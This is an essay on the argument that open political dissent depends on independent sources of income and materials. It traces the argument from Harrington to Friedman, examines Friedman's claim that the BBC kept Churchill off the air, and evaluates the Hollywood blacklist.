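# Independent economic resources as a precondition for political dissent

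## What the claim says and where it comes from

Political writers have argued since at least the seventeenth century that people who depend on a ruler for their livelihood cannot oppose him. The best-known modern version comes from the American economist Milton Friedman, who in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) asked how anyone could campaign for capitalism in a socialist state. The claim is that open political opposition survives only where its members can get a living, money, materials, premises and a way to reach the public from someone other than the power they oppose. A single power that controlled all of these could end opposition without imprisoning anyone, by refusing to hire, sell to, lend to or rent to its opponents.

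### Three claims it resembles

The claim is that political opposition requires independent resources, though it may require other things too. It does not imply that markets are sufficient for freedom. Chile under Augusto Pinochet is therefore not a counterexample. It had private firms, landlords and printers, and its government sold off state companies while it jailed and killed its critics. A counterexample would be a country where dissenters kept going for years even though the power they opposed controlled every job, all the paper and every meeting hall.

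The claim also differs from the view that free speech needs only a legal right. A constitutional guarantee stops a government from prosecuting a pamphlet's author, but it does not oblige an employer to keep her on, a printer to take her order or a landlord to rent her a room. Anyone who thinks the legal right is enough has to assume that these people will largely disregard what the government wants, which is a strong assumption where the government employs them too.

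Dissenters may oppose a company, a church, a party or the leading families of a small town, although the claim also gets confused with the view that only the state is to be feared. Any of these powers can use economic reprisal, which means punishing someone's politics by taking away a job, credit, housing, customers or benefits. Most of the writers below feared the state above all, but they acknowledged that other powers could do this too.

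### The terms, and a leaflet

Dissent here means open, non-violent advocacy, by one person or an organized group, against those in power or the existing order. The definition excludes private diaries and armed groups because neither is much help in assessing the claim. A diary costs almost nothing to keep, and an armed group can take its supplies by force.

Independent resources are income, money, materials or premises that the power being opposed cannot withhold, even if it provides them. A lecturer at a state university has an independent income if she criticizes a mining company, but not if she criticizes the minister who can dismiss her. A state pension that no official can cut off is independent even when its recipient opposes the state.

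A command economy is one in which the state owns most enterprises and assigns goods and jobs by plan. In *Liberalism*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1927) described the pure case, in which the government alone decides what to produce, how to produce it and how to distribute it. He thought it made little difference whether voters had chosen that government, since everyone below the highest officials would still spend their working lives carrying out its orders. He distinguished this case from state railways and municipal utilities, which buy from private suppliers and operate among private firms. An AI allocator, which nobody has built, is a single AI system that decides what is produced and who receives it, for every good.

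Suppose six tenants want to print a leaflet against the mayor of their town. They need four things. The first is a living (wages, food and a flat), both while they write the leaflet and after their names have appeared on it, which is harder. They also need money for the cause, in this case to pay the printer; materials and premises, meaning paper, ink, a machine and somewhere to meet; and a way to reach the public, such as letterboxes, a street corner or a newsagent's counter. Any one of these needs can go unmet while the other three are met. For example, if the town hall employs two of the tenants and owns the flats of the other four, they may have the leaflets printed but be unwilling to hand them out for fear of losing their jobs or homes.

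In a market economy, the tenants can buy paper, hire a hall and pay one of their number to campaign full time if they have enough money. Their four needs are then nearly a single need for money. In a command economy, planners assign the paper and the hall, and money buys little without an allocation, so the tenants have to meet each need separately.

### The idea before Friedman

James Harrington, an English political theorist, based his account of government on who owns the land. "He who wants bread is his servant that will feed him", he wrote in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), and a man who feeds a whole people has them under his rule. A country's government will tend towards absolute monarchy if one person owns most of the land, and towards a republic if the people own it. Harrington's remedy was a law that capped the size of landed estates. He wanted to explain who ends up governing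 and said little about critics of the government, but the later argument relies on the same mechanism, in which people obey those who feed them.

Alexander Hamilton (1788) applied the claim to judges in *The Federalist 79*, which defended the draft American constitution. He wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", and argued that judges who had to ask the legislature for money each year would never be separate from it. Under the draft, the legislature would still pay judges, but a clause said that their pay "shall not be diminished during their continuance in office".

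He reported that some state constitutions had already promised judges permanent salaries, but that legislatures had found ways around the loose wording. A fixed sum would not work either, because money loses value, and generous pay in 1788 might be inadequate fifty years later. The clause therefore let the legislature raise a judge's salary but never lower it. A hostile legislature can still reduce the salary's real value by leaving it unchanged while prices rise. The clause also covers only a few officeholders, who already have their posts for life, and does nothing for the six tenants. But it shows that a payment can be independent of the body that makes it, if that body has lost the power to stop it.

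William Blackstone, the English jurist, used the same premise to defend the property qualification for voters in the first volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). He wrote that its true purpose was to exclude people so poor that others regarded them as having "no will of their own". If they had votes, he argued, they would sell them or cast them as their masters wished. Hamilton had quoted this passage in a pamphlet of 1775. The premise that dependence leads to obedience can therefore be used to argue either for making dependent people independent or for denying them the vote.

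The secret ballot, which Britain adopted in 1872, provided a third response in the case of voting. An employer who cannot see how someone voted cannot easily punish them for it. Secrecy cannot protect dissent in the same way, because dissent is open by definition. An untraceable leaflet lacks much of what a public opposition is meant to provide, such as a named group to join, a person to answer questions, and a candidate. This is one reason the argument about subsistence lost its force for elections but not for opposition.

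The Anglo-French writer Hilaire Belloc applied the argument to industrial society. In *The Servile State* (1912) he argued that a capitalism in which a few people owned property and most did not was too insecure to last, and that attempts at socialist reform would instead produce a society in which the propertyless received security, a guaranteed minimum and insurance against unemployment, but the law would compel them to work for those who still owned property. Unlike most later writers who used the argument, Belloc worried as much about private owners as about officials. His remedy, similar to Harrington's, was to spread property widely enough that most families owned some.

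Mises put opposition at the centre of the claim. He wrote in *Liberalism* that private property allows "other forces to arise side by side with and in opposition to political power". But in the same chapter he held that every government dislikes private property and tolerates it only under compulsion, and that in an industrial country few things benefit a government more than attacking the rich, because the masses are easily stirred up against them. If that is right, property can protect the opposition only while the government is compelled to respect it. Mises thought unanimous public opinion provided that compulsion, but an opposition usually lacks such support.

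In the 1950s Mises applied the point to printing, in a passage of *The Anti-Capitalistic Mentality* that now circulates as Mises Daily's *Freedom of the Press* (1954). He argued that a government that owns all the presses alone determines who has the time and opportunity to write and what gets printed, so the press cannot be free. As an argument about the third need, materials and premises, this is hard to fault. But Mises concluded that a free press requires private control of the means of production in general, and his argument establishes only that the presses must not all be in the same hands. A state could own the steelworks and leave printing shops, paper mills and bookshops alone. Mises also complained that in the West the main tool of oppression was the boycott, which labour unions used to frighten publishers into silence, so by his own account a private group could use economic pressure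 to silence publishers even where the presses were private.

Friedrich Hayek, Mises's fellow Austrian, gave the fullest statement before Friedman in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that private property protects people who own nothing almost as much as those who own a great deal, because when many owners act independently "nobody has complete power over us". His best example is a member of a small racial or religious minority, who he says is freer with no property, provided that others in the community have some and can employ him, than he would be as the nominal owner of a share in everything. On this account, a dissenter need not be rich, but somebody who sympathizes with him, or at least doesn't mind him, has to be able to hire him. People whose friends are all as poor as they are get no protection from this arrangement.

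Hayek accepted that private economic power can coerce, but denied that it is ever complete. He was answering Benjamin Lippincott, who had written that a planning board would have no more power than private boards of directors already exercise collectively. Hayek replied that these boards exercise no collective power so long as they do not combine, and that power divided among many people is smaller in total than the same power held by one. If employers do combine, by agreement or out of a shared fear, a worker who offends one of them offends them all, and by Hayek's own reasoning loses the protection that divided power gave.

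### Trotsky's sentence and Hayek's

The line most often quoted for this idea comes from Leon Trotsky, a communist who helped lead the revolution of 1917 and was in exile when he wrote it. *The Revolution Betrayed* (Trotsky, 1937) describes the party purges of late 1935 and early 1936, which by his account expelled hundreds of thousands of members, including several tens of thousands as "Trotskyists". The police arrested the most active, and Stalin used the party newspaper *Pravda* to advise local bodies not to give the others work. Trotsky wrote that in a country where the state is the sole employer, "this means death by slow starvation."

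Hayek's version, which he set at the head of his chapter on security and freedom, reads "opposition means death by slow starvation". It puts "opposition" in place of "this", which referred to an instruction not to hire certain people. *The Evil of Leon Trotsky Revisited*, a post by a native Russian speaker on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, compares both versions with the original, which uses *eta mera*, "this measure". In Trotsky's sentence, starvation results from the combination of a sole employer and an order to that employer's managers, whereas in Hayek's the sole employer is enough.

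The blog post also explains why the difference suited each man. Trotsky wanted other people to run the state's monopoly of employment, not to end it, and he wanted freedom for Soviet parties only. His wording allows for a state that is the sole employer and still pays its opponents, which Hayek's wording rules out. The economist Bryan Caplan, who compared the two texts at Econlib (2009), thought that Trotsky meant what libertarians take him to mean. Trotsky did mean it about Stalin's Russia, but the general law is Hayek's.

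The two sentences also need different evidence. Trotsky's is a report by an interested party, who was abroad and who admitted that nobody could count the victims until the police archives opened. Hayek's is a universal statement, so a single state employer that kept its opponents on the payroll would refute it as worded. On a weaker reading, which survives such a case, the monopoly deters dissent because people expect to lose their livelihood. Hamilton's judges would have bent to the legislature without an actual pay cut, because they knew one was possible. Likewise, a sole employer who has never dismissed a critic may have very few critics to dismiss. Evidence for this reading would therefore include an absence of opposition as well as opponents who were starved.

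Trotsky also recorded, though not in the famous sentence, that the authorities prosecuted relatives who helped exiles and punished mutual aid among the exiles as conspiracy. They would hardly have done this if control of jobs had been enough. People without wages were getting food from family and friends, so the state had to cut off that help too.

Hayek's wording has largely replaced Trotsky's original. Wikipedia's *The Road to Serfdom* reports that Max Eastman arranged the abridgement of Hayek's book that *Reader's Digest* printed in April 1945. Eastman had translated Trotsky's book into English, and Hayek quotes him as an old communist won over to private property. The condensed text reproduced by FEE (2015), a free-market foundation, introduces the line with "It has been well said that" and omits Trotsky's name. Hicks, in *Leon Trotsky on who gets to eat under socialism*, wrongly prints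 Hayek's sentence as a quotation from Trotsky's eleventh chapter.

All these writers assumed that a monopoly of subsistence has to work through people, such as clerks, foremen, and the local officials who read *Pravda* and usually did as it advised. A single AI allocator would replace these people and leave no second employer, no sympathetic shopkeeper, and no relative with anything to spare that it had not assigned. Hayek's protection, many owners acting independently, would be gone by definition. Hamilton's might survive, since it required only a paymaster that could not stop paying. Whether dissent could survive under such a system, and whether a guaranteed share could protect a whole population as the salary clause was meant to protect judges, depends on how well the claim holds up in cases where people have tried to oppose the power that fed them.

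## Friedman's example of a campaigner for capitalism in a socialist state

Friedman tested the claim on an imaginary socialist country. In the first chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he observed that people in capitalist societies are free to campaign for socialism, and asked how a socialist society could leave its people free to campaign for capitalism. He had asked the same question a year earlier in *New Individualist Review*, a student-edited magazine at Chicago, in an essay that Liberty Fund reprinted as Friedman (1981), *Capitalism and Freedom*. In that essay he assumed that the country's leaders and public "seriously wish" to allow the campaign. This rules out censorship and secret police as obstacles, so any remaining difficulty has to come from the state's ownership of what the campaigner needs.

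### The campaigner's difficulties

The campaigner needs an income, and every job in the country is a state job. The government would therefore have to promise not to dismiss employees who wanted to abolish the system, which Friedman called a "self-denying ordinance". He thought the American investigations of suspected communists after 1945 showed how hard it is for a government to tolerate radicals among its own employees. But he called this "the least of the hurdles" and supposed that the government had overcome it. Hayek had written as if losing one's wage were the only danger, whereas Friedman thought that a campaigner with a completely secure job would still make no progress.

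A campaigner for capitalism could not pay for halls, pamphlets and airtime out of one salary. Friedman allowed that a socialist country might have very rich people, but he expected nearly all of them to be senior officials, or authors and actors whom the officials favoured. The government might tolerate a clerk who argued for capitalism in his spare time, but it would hardly let a minister pay for the clerk's pamphlets. The clerk could ask a great many other clerks for small donations, but they would give only if they already agreed with him, and he would need the money to persuade them.

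Even if the campaigner in the socialist country finds the money, he still has to persuade a government mill to sell him paper, a government press to print on it, a government post office to deliver the result and a government agency to rent him a hall. If each would agree four times in five, and each decided separately, all four would agree only about two times in five, and he has to ask again for the next issue. Money was nearly enough for the six tenants in a market economy, because the man who sells paper there neither knows nor cares whether it will carry the *Wall Street Journal* or the communist *Worker*, and a customer who can choose among several mills needs only one of them to agree.

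### The patron and the publisher

Friedman's answer to the clerk's money problem was the patron, a wealthy person who pays for a cause before it has a following. His oldest example was Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx with income from a Manchester cotton firm. His American examples were Anita McCormick Blaine, Frederick Vanderbilt Field and Corliss Lamont, who all came from rich families and gave to left-wing causes. He thought people seldom noticed that inequality of wealth protected political freedom in this way.

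The protection comes from the number of patrons, not their generosity. If only one rich person in a thousand would back a strange idea, a country with ten thousand rich people contains about ten backers for it, and its author needs to find only one. If a single treasury makes the decision, and is no more open-minded than the average rich person, the author's chance is one in a thousand. This reasoning depends on the rich disagreeing with one another, because ten thousand people who read the same newspapers and fear the same things may include no backer at all.

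Somebody with money may also pay for an idea without believing it. A publisher who competes with others cannot afford to print only what he agrees with, so he asks whether enough people will buy the book. He advances the cost and the readers repay him later, so many small payments can finance a campaign without anyone having to persuade the readers first. Marx benefited from this as well as from Engels's support. In the 1850s the *New-York Tribune*, a commercial newspaper, paid him for several hundred articles, some of which Engels had written for him. But a publisher can only do this for things that people buy, which excludes leaflets that campaigners give away and funds for people who have lost their jobs.

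Friedman also wrote that radical movements in capitalist societies had never started on small sums from many people. This is wrong about how established movements support themselves. By 1914 the German Social Democrats had about a million dues-paying members and some ninety daily newspapers. The claim holds up better for how movements begin. Ferdinand Lassalle, who in 1863 founded one of the two organizations that merged into that party, lived on an annuity from a countess whose divorce case he had fought.

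### A state bureau for subversion

Friedman then imagined a socialist government so anxious to preserve freedom that it set up a bureau to subsidize subversive propaganda. He asked how the bureau would choose whom to support. If it paid everyone who applied, it would soon run out of money, because a high enough price attracts a large supply of anything, including advocates of radical causes. If it did not pay everyone, it would have to ration the money. Friedman left open how it would do so, but implied that officials would end up deciding which of their opponents deserved help.

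Friedman's point about supply is sound for a bureau that pays people a good wage to be radicals, but weaker for one that pays only for paper and the hire of a hall, since few people would take up a cause they did not believe in for free paper. The state could also ration the money without officials judging which dissenters are worthy. A law could divide it by votes, as Germany's does among its parties, or by lot, or give every citizen an equal sum to spend as they like, as Alaska does with part of its oil money. Each rule has faults; dividing by votes, for example, gives nothing to a group that has not yet stood for election. Friedman did not discuss such rules in the chapter.

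Friedman had another reason for disliking the bureau. He argued that no society could be stable if advocating radical change cost nothing, and that people ought to make sacrifices for causes they believe in. But he required that the cost of advocating an unpopular cause be "tolerable and not prohibitive".

This standard is useful because it shifts the question from whether a country permits dissent to how much a dissenter loses by it. But it is vague, because Friedman gave no way to tell a tolerable loss from a prohibitive one, and the same loss can be tolerable for one person and prohibitive for another. Three months without pay would inconvenience a lawyer with savings, but a cleaner may lose her flat. Even a loss that the average citizen could bear may deter nearly everyone from going first, when the risks are highest and the cause has no funds to help anyone.

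### The argument as premises

Friedman's case has six premises, and most of them are claims about how people and institutions behave.

1. An open campaign has to meet the same four needs as the tenants' leaflet. (Empirical, though hardly anyone disputes it.)
2. In a socialist economy the state is the only employer and the only supplier of paper, printing, postage and halls. (True by definition of the imaginary country.)
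3. The only rich people in such an economy are senior officials and those they favour, and they will not pay for a campaign against the system. (Empirical.)
4. A new campaign cannot start on small gifts from many people. (Empirical.)
5. No state fund for dissenters could choose among applicants without running out of money or favouring those whom officials like. (Empirical. One fund that worked would refute it.)
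6. State employers, mills, presses and landlords will not reliably go on serving the campaigners, even under a government that wants them to. (Empirical.)

It follows that an open campaign for capitalism is unlikely to survive in a socialist economy, but not that it cannot. Near the start of the essay, Friedman called "democratic socialism" a contradiction in terms, but such a contradiction must follow from definitions alone, and only the premise about ownership is a definition. By the end he had retreated, writing in both versions that he could not call freedom under socialism "utterly impossible". He claimed only that the difficulties were real, and that no socialist who also valued freedom had made a respectable start on institutions to overcome them.

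Friedman supported the empirical premises mostly with history. He knew of no society that had a large measure of political freedom without leaving most of its economy to something like private enterprise. He listed Fascist Italy, Fascist Spain and Tsarist Russia as places that had private enterprise but not political freedom. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman*, a sympathetic guide from a Canadian free-market think tank, adds figures from the institute's own rankings of 159 countries. Nineteen of the twenty countries ranked highest for personal freedom are in the top quarter for economic freedom, and the other, Iceland, is above the median. The United Arab Emirates ranks 9th for economic freedom and 149th for personal freedom.

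The combination Friedman doubted has not occurred among the countries ranked, but these figures cannot establish why. Most of the states that have owned nearly everything were ruled by a single party that did not want to allow opposition, so they never tested the case he described, in which the government wants dissent and fails to get it. Friedman's own account of post-war Britain is an example of political freedom restraining economic control instead. The Labour government took the power to direct people into jobs, hardly used it and then gave it up because the public objected.

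### Did the BBC silence Churchill?

The chapter also contains a real example, which is missing from the essay. Friedman wrote that from 1933 until the outbreak of war Winston Churchill, a member of Parliament and former cabinet minister who was trying to warn the country about Hitler, was not allowed to speak on British radio, because the BBC was a government monopoly and his position was too "controversial". (In the essay he had mentioned the BBC only to doubt that it would have hired the writers whom Hollywood blacklisted.)

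Churchill did speak on the BBC in those years. On 16 January 1934 he gave a talk on world affairs called "Whither Britain?", the notes for which appear in Churchill Archives Centre's *Speeches*. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), he followed H. G. Wells in a weekly series that an American network also carried, and he used the talk to cite the danger of war and stress national defence. That November he spoke in a series on "The Causes of War", giving the warning that Friedman believed the BBC had kept off the air. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, he sent the text in advance to the Foreign Office, where an official queried the passages suggesting that Germany was plotting a war in the near future. The Spectator's *Mr. Churchill on the League* (1934) summarised the broadcast as a demand that Britain build the strongest air force in Europe.

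Churchill spoke again in January 1935, against self-government for India. In the spring of 1937 he made a charity appeal and gave a talk on the British Empire, both of which the Churchill Archives Centre lists.

But Churchill did have a grievance against the BBC. In December 1929 he offered it £100 of his own money to speak on politics for half an hour. Sterling (2005) reports that the BBC's head, Sir John Reith, refused, saying that it took political speakers only from the main parties and not as individuals. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Broadcasting*, Reith also cited a clause in the BBC's licence that would have barred it from taking the money. When Churchill asked in early 1931 to speak on India, the BBC said its governors had to consult the whips of the three parties before answering. The governors then turned him down. Sterling attributes this refusal to the BBC's habit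 of going along with reasonable requests from the government in office.

Two years later the BBC left him out of its autumn series of political talks, along with the former prime minister David Lloyd George and the former foreign secretary Austen Chamberlain. All three protested. According to Papers Past's *B.B.C. in Trouble*, the BBC's chairman replied that there was room only for ministers and the official opposition. That source, a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, confuses Austen with his half-brother Neville. Churchill drafted a press statement, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, accusing the BBC of a concerted attempt to promote government policy and suppress its critics.

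Sterling counts only a handful of BBC appearances by Churchill and notes that he spoke more often on American networks, which paid him well. In October 1938, after the Munich agreement, he warned American listeners on one of these networks about the abandonment of Czechoslovakia. The Churchill Archives Centre holds the proofs of that talk. Churchill himself later exaggerated his exclusion, telling his doctor in 1952 that the BBC had kept him off the air for eleven years.

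Friedman's version is therefore false, and the true version supports a smaller claim. Churchill had a seat in Parliament, a large income from books and journalism, newspapers that printed him, and halls to speak in. The BBC controlled part of his access to the public, and it limited his airtime without banning him. Its rule was especially bad for a dissenter inside a governing party, because party whips nominated the speakers and his own whips had no reason to nominate him. The Spectator's *The Right to Broadcast* (1931) commented that his absence from the BBC's panel on India could hardly be an oversight.

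Retellings have also added errors to the story. In the Fraser Institute's version, the state-owned radio and television networks ruled Churchill's views on Germany too far outside the mainstream and refused to sell him airtime. But the BBC did not sell airtime to anyone, Churchill made his offer of £100 three years before Hitler took power, and regular television did not begin until late 1936, when very few people had sets.

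American radio in the same decade suggests that private networks would have served him better, up to a point. CBS dropped the radio priest Charles Coughlin in 1931, and he bought time from independent stations and built a larger audience than before. Competition between broadcasters protected him until 1939, when their trade association adopted a code against selling time for controversial subjects. Within about a year he was off the air.

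### Macpherson's objection

In "Elegant Tombstones", a 1968 article in the *Canadian Journal of Political Science*, the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson attacked the claim in Friedman's chapter that markets coordinate people without coercing them. Friedman began with households that could each produce everything they needed, and so would trade only if they gained by it. He then argued that exchange in a modern economy with firms and money is still voluntary as long as people are free to refuse any particular exchange. On his account, a worker is protected from coercion by one employer because there are others to work for.

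Macpherson replied that the households were free because they had the "freedom not to enter into any exchange at all", which most people in a capitalist economy lack. These people own no land or machinery to live from, so they have to sell their labour to somebody. Macpherson thought Friedman would agree that where there is no choice there is coercion, and concluded that Friedman's demonstration that capitalism avoids coercion fails.

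The economist Ronald Crowley answered Macpherson the next year. Crowley (1969), *A Comment on Professor Macpherson's Interpretation of Friedman's Capitalism and Freedom*, objected that Friedman had been arguing about efficiency, using economists' usual assumptions about perfect markets and the distribution of wealth, and that Macpherson had replied with ethics. Crowley pointed out that where those assumptions fail, Friedman himself accepted a role for the state if it could be shown to decide better than individuals. He also thought Macpherson had barely touched the weakest part of Friedman's position, the question of how far the distribution of wealth affects people's ability to make decisions at all. Macpherson (1969), in *Interpretation vs. Criticism*, responded that he had criticized the logic of specific arguments without interpreting them, and that Crowley was the one speculating about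 unstated assumptions.

Macpherson is right on the narrow point that freedom to refuse any particular employer is not freedom to refuse them all, whatever one assumes about efficiency. But his objection weakens the argument about coercion more than the argument about dissent. A printer who has to work for a living can still campaign against the government if it does not control his employer, and a market can supply such an employer. If he campaigns against employers as a class, however, he has to earn his living from the people he opposes.

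Crowley's point about wealth matters more here. Two people may have the same legal right to leave an employer they have offended, but one has a year's savings and the other has two weeks'. A negative income tax, which Friedman proposed in a later chapter of the same book, would be a partial remedy. The state would pay anyone whose income fell below a set level. If the payment were large enough to live on, people could refuse every employer, as Friedman's imaginary households could. He proposed it to relieve poverty, not to protect dissent. To protect a critic of the government, the payment would also need a safeguard like Hamilton's clause on judges' pay.

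*Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman*, published in *Dissent*, an American magazine of the democratic left, also found little evidence that a free market causes political freedom in countries like the United States. *Friedman, Liberalism and the Meaning of Negative Freedom* (1998) argued that the unrestricted accumulation of private property may itself limit individual freedom, and that this defeats Friedman's case for economic freedom as a necessary condition of political freedom. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because Friedman said that capitalism was necessary, not that it was sufficient, and the dangers of private wealth do not show that opponents of a government can manage without any independent owners.

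### Whether patrons pay for anything the rich dislike

Friedman's own examples disprove the strong form of a simpler complaint by critics of the patron, that rich people will fund only causes that rich people can tolerate. Engels paid for *Capital*. Field, a Vanderbilt by descent, supported American communists and went to prison in 1951 for refusing to name the contributors to a bail fund for them.

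The complaint still holds in a weaker form. Even if a few patrons will pay for revolution, the rich are not a fair sample of the public, and they decide which causes get an early start. A cause with romantic or intellectual appeal may find a patron like Engels, while a dispute over drains on a poor estate probably will not, however many people it affects. Patrons can also change the causes they fund, since a group that is independent of the government but relies on one patron's money will think about what that patron wants to hear. Friedman could answer that the group may look for another patron, but the strength of that answer depends on how many patrons there are for that particular cause.

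### What socialists proposed

Friedman challenged socialists to design institutions that would let dissent survive under socialism. Socialists had already made a few attempts, though none was a full design. Trotsky made one in 1935, in an article for the American magazine *Liberty* about what a communist United States would be like. He proposed that the state should own the presses and divide printing, meeting halls and airtime among groups of citizens in proportion to their votes. This answers Friedman's question about rationing, since no official has to judge what a group wants to say. But a new group with no votes would get no paper with which to win any. Trotsky admitted that his rule would do little for small groups, but he thought that new ideas had always had to prove their right to exist.

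The Welsh critic Raymond Williams took up the problem of materials in *Communications*, published the same year as Friedman's book. He wanted the public to own the means of communication that were too expensive for individuals, such as theatres and presses, and to lease them to groups of writers, journalists and performers who would run them independently. Unlike Trotsky's plan, this would give a dissenter more than one group to approach, but somebody would still have to decide which groups get leases and which leases to renew.

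Another answer is to question how much of Friedman's argument depends on private ownership. Hayek's many independent owners could be cooperatives, town councils, churches and trade unions, which can also own mills. An economy made up of them would have many employers and few capitalists. Friedman might have replied that a government able to charter such bodies can also revoke their charters. That is true, but private ownership doesn't remove the risk, since governments have also confiscated private presses.

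## The Hollywood blacklist and the dismissals of the McCarthy years

Friedman also described a real case of private employers punishing dissent. From late 1947, the American film studios refused to hire people they believed were communists. Friedman thought communism would destroy all freedom, but he still called the ban "a thoroughly unfree act" in a passage from *Capitalism and Freedom* reprinted by Econlib. He nevertheless saw the episode as evidence for the market, because producers who wanted good scripts kept buying them from banned writers who used false names. He concluded that the blacklist "didn't work" because maintaining it cost employers money.

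### Hearings, lists and clearance

In October 1947 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged subversion, summoned 41 witnesses from the film industry. Nineteen announced that they would not answer its questions. Ten of them, mostly screenwriters, took the stand and refused to discuss their politics, arguing that the First Amendment protected them. The House cited these men, the Hollywood Ten, for contempt of Congress. They eventually went to prison for refusing to answer, since the committee had no power to jail anyone for being a communist.

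The committee wanted the studios to act as well. Its chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, told the studio head Jack Warner that he couldn't understand why the producers "don't do something", according to a transcript in Lantern, an online archive of film history. A month later about fifty executives, who by Time's account represented virtually every American film producer, met at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. In the Association of Motion Picture Producers' *The Waldorf Statement* (1947), they announced that they would dismiss or suspend the Ten without pay and would "not knowingly employ a Communist". They admitted that this risked hurting innocent people, and they asked Congress for a law on communists in private industry. The head of the independent producers' society wrote to his members that each studio would decide for itself who was a communist.

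The studios had an agreement but no list, so other people supplied the names. In June 1950 three former FBI agents, trading as American Business Consultants, published *Red Channels*, a one-dollar booklet naming 151 people in radio and television and the causes they had supposedly supported. A disclaimer at the front conceded that the listed activities might have been innocent, which made it almost impossible for anyone named to win damages. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, printed 122 names in its magazine in 1951. *Report on Blacklisting* (Cogley, 1956), commissioned by a civil liberties foundation, found that few people in the industry sincerely shared American Business Consultants' political judgements but nearly everyone followed them when hiring.

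Time's *Cinema* (1951) reported that the House committee issued a report in April 1951 listing over 350 prominent citizens. The committee also resumed its Hollywood hearings that year, calling hundreds of witnesses. They could satisfy the committee by naming other people, or they could decline to answer under the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, but employers tended to treat a refusal as a confession. In all, witnesses named 324 people, 212 of them from the film industry.

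The process of getting back into work was called clearance. Film producers sent letters to the American Legion's headquarters, where James O'Neil, its director of publications, ruled on them. According to Cogley's report, O'Neil usually took the word of his friend George Sokolsky, a newspaper columnist. The actor Edward G. Robinson, whom *Red Channels* had listed, spent thousands of dollars trying to clear himself. According to Bleecker Street's *Red Channels*, he settled in 1952 for writing a Legion magazine article called "How the Reds Made a Sucker Out of Me". Clearance thus took money, but it mainly required a public renunciation, in which people often named others.

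### How the blacklisted lived

Dalton Trumbo, one of the Ten, was earning $75,000 a script when MGM dismissed him. The King brothers, who made cheap films outside the studio system, then hired him. They paid him $3,750 for *Gun Crazy* (1950), a twentieth of his old fee, according to the Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research's *Dalton Trumbo*. Trumbo had debts and a legal appeal to pay for. TCM's *The Big Idea* quotes Frank King as saying later that the brothers had seen a chance to get a fine writer they could not otherwise afford. Trumbo denied that this was brutal exploitation. He said that many independents had never paid more and that he had dropped into their market.

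Blacklisted writers sold scripts under invented names or through a front, someone with an acceptable name who submitted the work as his own. According to Consortium News, the front did little or no writing and took a percentage of the fee. Trumbo's friend Ian McLellan Hunter submitted Trumbo's story for *Roman Holiday* (1953) as his own. It won an Academy Award, which neither man could safely explain. Hunter was an unusual front because the studio then hired him to write the screenplay, and he did much of the work.

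According to Time's *Hollywood*, Trumbo wrote about thirty films under assumed names, working in prison, in Mexico and at home. He wrote in 1957 that actors and directors were unlucky, whereas a writer needed only "paper, a pencil, and a nice clean cell". A producer can use a script without anyone learning who wrote it, but actors are hired for their faces and voices, and directors have to work in front of a whole crew. Even among writers, Cogley judged that the black market was open only to the best, because producers wanted writers at script meetings and the fronts who lent their names had egos.

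Some of the accused looked for work abroad, including the actors Larry Parks and Paul Robeson. The State Department took away Robeson's passport in 1950 and did not return it until 1958, so he could not turn to foreign employers in those years. Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, found that accused actors did not generally make up for lost American work with more foreign film or television appearances.

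### Whether the list failed

Friedman's evidence came from one article. In January 1959 Time reported that the industry had barred about 150 writers, plus an estimated 75 actors, producers and musicians, and that blacklist members were reportedly writing at least 15% of current films. The magazine ran the story when Trumbo was revealed as "Robert Rich", the mysterious winner of an Oscar for *The Brave One*, which the King brothers had produced. Frank King told the magazine that every company in town had used blacklisted people. Friedman's passage, as Econlib prints it, has 150 actors instead of 150 writers, which hides how much his argument depends on work that people can do unseen.

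The 15% figure is for the twelfth year of the ban. It counts films, not fees, and leaves out writers who sold nothing. King had an interest in claiming that everyone had done what he did. A scholar who interviewed Trumbo repeatedly, beginning in 1970, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Dalton Trumbo’s Real Role in ‘Roman Holiday’* that the list was "extremely effective". He said the major studios kept to it quite faithfully until about 1959, and most of the black-market work went to producers outside the studio system. He also wrote that Trumbo orchestrated a campaign to make the list look as if it were failing, so that the industry would drop it. Friedman may therefore have taken some of his evidence from Trumbo's publicity.

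Time reported that Dalton Trumbo's income fell by 90% for his first eight years on the blacklist and then rose above its old level. He still lost more than seven years' pay, and he was the most successful of the blacklisted writers. Milton Friedman's own standard was that dissent should carry a tolerable cost. Trumbo's loss was borderline by that standard, and the cost to an actor who could find no work at all was well beyond tolerable.

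Still, Friedman was right that competition among producers weakened the blacklist. The Waldorf agreement carried no penalty, and nobody could order the King brothers not to buy a script. The director Otto Preminger and the actor-producer Kirk Douglas also made a commercial decision when they publicly credited Trumbo for *Exodus* and *Spartacus* in 1960. In a country with a single film producer, Trumbo would have had no low-budget rival to approach, and the ban might have continued even after public opinion changed.

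### What accusation cost

The economists Tan and Wang compiled a list of 130 actors, 119 writers and 24 directors accused from about 1950 onwards, leaving out the nineteen witnesses of 1947. They matched each accused actor with former co-stars of the same sex, similar age and similar record who had not been accused, and counted the films and television episodes each appeared in every year from 1930 to 1970. The two groups had similar careers until 1950. By 1954 the accused were appearing in 2.15 fewer titles a year, compared with a sample average of 1.45. The gap closed around 1957, though it lasted longer for women and for people who had not cooperated with the committee.

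Writers lost even more relative to their usual output, which weakens the idea that they could hide behind pseudonyms. The count includes pseudonymous work only where somebody later identified the author, so it probably exaggerates their losses, but most of them were evidently not doing as well as Trumbo. Accused actors who had testified as friendly witnesses lost less, and their loss was no longer statistically significant after a year.

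Nearly all the actors' losses came from television. A film studio could risk offending some people if the controversy drew others to the box office. Television depended on sponsors, who wanted everyone to buy their soap or cigarettes and gained nothing by annoying even a small group. The producer Mark Goodson described their attitude as "Why buy yourself a headache?" Friedman thought the desire for profit had undermined the blacklist, as it did with the King brothers, but in television it kept the list going.

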